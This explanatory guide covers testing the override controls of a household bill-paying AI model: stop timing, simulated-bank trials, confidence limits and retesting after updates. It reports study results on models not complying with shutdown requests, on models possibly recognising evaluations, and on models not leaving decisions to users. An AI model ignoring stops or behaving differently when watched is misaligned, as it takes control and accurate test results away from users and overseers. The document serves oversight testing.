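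To override a decision, a person needs time to notice the problem, reach a control and wait for it to take effect. Suppose the assistant notifies the user at 8 PM on Thursday of a payment due to leave at 6 PM on Friday. If the user reads the message at 10 AM on Friday and cancels the payment within a minute, they have almost eight hours to spare. If the bank instead sends payments immediately, the same user is 14 hours too late.

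The trial should measure the share of people who act before the deadline rather than their average time. It should test the people who will have the power to override, on their own phones and without advance notice, because the app's developer will find the button much faster than someone like the user's father.

### A test for the bill payer

The household should test the override on a copy of its accounts, using a simulated bank that keeps its own log, because the assistant's statement that it has stopped is not evidence that it has.

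| Part of the test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases | Mixes 40 invoices that need a question with 60 that don't | Few missed deferrals, without many needless ones |
| Random stops | Sends 300 stops, each in a different job and at a random moment | The bank accepts no payment after an agreed limit, such as 5 seconds |
| Lost connection | Cuts the link to the bank just after a stop | The app reports that it can't confirm the stop, and no old payment goes out when the link returns |
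| Absent user | Leaves every question unanswered for three days | The assistant follows the agreed fallback and never treats silence as approval |
| Named third party | Has the daughter pause a payment and then try to approve one | The pause works and expires on time, and the approval fails |
| Sub-agents | Stops the assistant while other agents are working for it | All work under the assistant's authority ends, and other work continues |

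The uncertain invoices should cover different kinds of doubt. One could have two plausible amounts, another could show a new account number, and a third could be genuine but outside the assistant's authority. For each, the tester should confirm that the assistant can't find the answer by itself and that it pays correctly once given the answer. Otherwise a wrong payment might result from poor arithmetic rather than a failure to ask.

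Suppose the assistant fails to ask about 4 of the 40 uncertain cases and asks needlessly about 9 of the 60 ordinary ones. In the test, the misses cost 200 pounds (50 each) and the needless questions cost 18 (2 each), but uncertain cases are far more common in the test than in real life. If one of the household's 20 monthly bills is uncertain, a 10% miss rate costs 5 pounds a month on average. Asking about 15% of the other 19 costs 5.70, slightly more than the misses.

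Stopping the assistant at random times prevents the tester from choosing only convenient moments, but random stops rarely land on brief ones. If the assistant spends 2 seconds of a 10-minute job sending a payment, a random stop has a 1 in 300 chance of landing during the payment. Even with 300 random stops, there is a 37% chance that all of them miss it. The tester should add some stops at moments known to be risky, such as during a payment or while the assistant is waiting for approval.

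To test how the override handles a lost connection, the tester should cut different links in turn. If the user's phone has no signal, another device should be able to send the stop command. If the assistant can't reach the bank, the assistant's permission should expire automatically within the promised time.

The tester can check whether the assistant accounts for the user's availability, as the model by Wang and colleagues does, by running the same bills with a user who answers at once and one who takes two days. If the assistant asks on the due date in both cases, it has not accounted for the delay.

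The part with the daughter tests what she can and can't do. She should be able to pause a 3,000-pound payment but not renew the pause every day, and she should see only the payments her father has agreed to share. The tester should also use an account that isn't on the list to try to pause and resume payments. Both attempts should fail, except that the pause may work if the household has decided to accept brief pauses from anyone.

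Stopping one agent may leave others running, and *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that it can also trigger new activity. For example, some software automatically restarts a program that has ended. The paper recommends that the test environment keep a record, which the agents can't change, of all the work each agent starts or delegates. Without a complete record, a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated work. In the household's case, the tester should check that the invoice reader has stopped and that the filing agent is still working for the accountant.

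### What 300 successes prove

Suppose the assistant passes all 300 random stops. This doesn't prove that it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures is

(1 − p)^300

An assistant that ignores one stop command in a hundred would still pass a test of 300 stop commands about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Passing all 300 therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones.

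If an override works in every trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 30 successes, the limit is still almost 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes each trial provides new information. Suppose the tester uses only 10 bills and stops each job 30 times. If the assistant either always stops on a given bill or never does, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 10. The upper limit is then 26% instead of 1%. Real tasks usually fall between these extremes.

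*ShutdownMod* shows how much treating repeated responses to the same task as independent can understate the uncertainty in a test result. DeepSeek gave 3,000 responses on SWE-bench, 60 for each of 50 tasks, and 3.6% were non-compliant. If the responses were independent, the 95% range would be about 2.9% to 4.3%. The researchers drew 50 tasks at random, allowing repeats, kept all of each task's responses together and recalculated the rate. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates ran from 1.5% to 6.2%. By that measure, the 3,000 responses carried about as much information as 240 independent ones.

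This method doesn't work when there are no failures, because every draw then gives a rate of zero. Gemini had no non-compliant responses in almost 3,000 SWE-chat trials. The upper limit on its non-compliance rate is about 0.1% if those trials were independent, but 5.8% if each of the 50 sessions counts only once.

A household should test the override on 300 different jobs rather than on 10 jobs repeated 30 times each. The resulting limit on the failure rate still applies only to jobs like those tested. A fraudster looks for cases the tester left out, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

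### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. *ShutdownMod* used two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts from ordinary use averaged 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real work.

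The stop request did much to reveal that the session was a test. Before it appeared, the judges' scores for the SWE-chat transcripts averaged only 0.43. Requests late in a session looked more natural than early ones, perhaps because the judges had seen more of the developer's real work by then. The scores don't show whether the models under test detected that they were being tested, or whether this changed their behaviour.

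Tests that replay recorded work also have limits. In *ShutdownMod*, the software blocked every task command, so a model that continued could do no damage, and a model that stopped had no running process to end. Replays work well for testing a model's response to many wordings and situations, because they are safe and take few resources. Only a live test can show whether a background payment still goes out, how many seconds the halt takes, or whether the user can find the button.

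A household can run a realistic but harmless live test with small payments between its own accounts. Once a month, someone could schedule a 1-pound transfer and then stop it, without telling the assistant that this is a drill. Twelve drills a year are far too few to measure a failure rate, but the household would soon find out if the button no longer works or someone has forgotten their password.

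### Testing again after an update

A newer model may be worse at leaving decisions to people. In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 38.4% for leaving important decisions to the user. GPT-4.1, released five months later, scored 3.5%, and GPT-5 scored 37.4% in August 2025. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent addition, scored 50.3, compared with 62.0 for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, compared with 41.7 for Opus 4.7, but that gap could be due to chance.

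The household should therefore repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, and after changes to the surrounding software, the connected services or the list of people who can pause payments. A model update is less likely to change a control outside the model, but a new model may start more actions in parallel and so expose a gap that the old model rarely reached.

A retest can be shorter than the original test. If the failure rate has risen to 5%, a set of 60 different stops has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the rate is still 1%, that chance is 45%, so one failure should prompt a longer test before anyone concludes that the update made things worse.

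Some cases should stay the same, so that the household can compare versions, and some should be new. Published tests can end up in a model's training data, which makes later scores less informative. Trinh and colleagues keep 100 of their 300 tasks private for this reason, and *ShutdownMod* can use newly recorded sessions. For the bill payer, the household could make new cases each month by changing a few details in last month's invoices.
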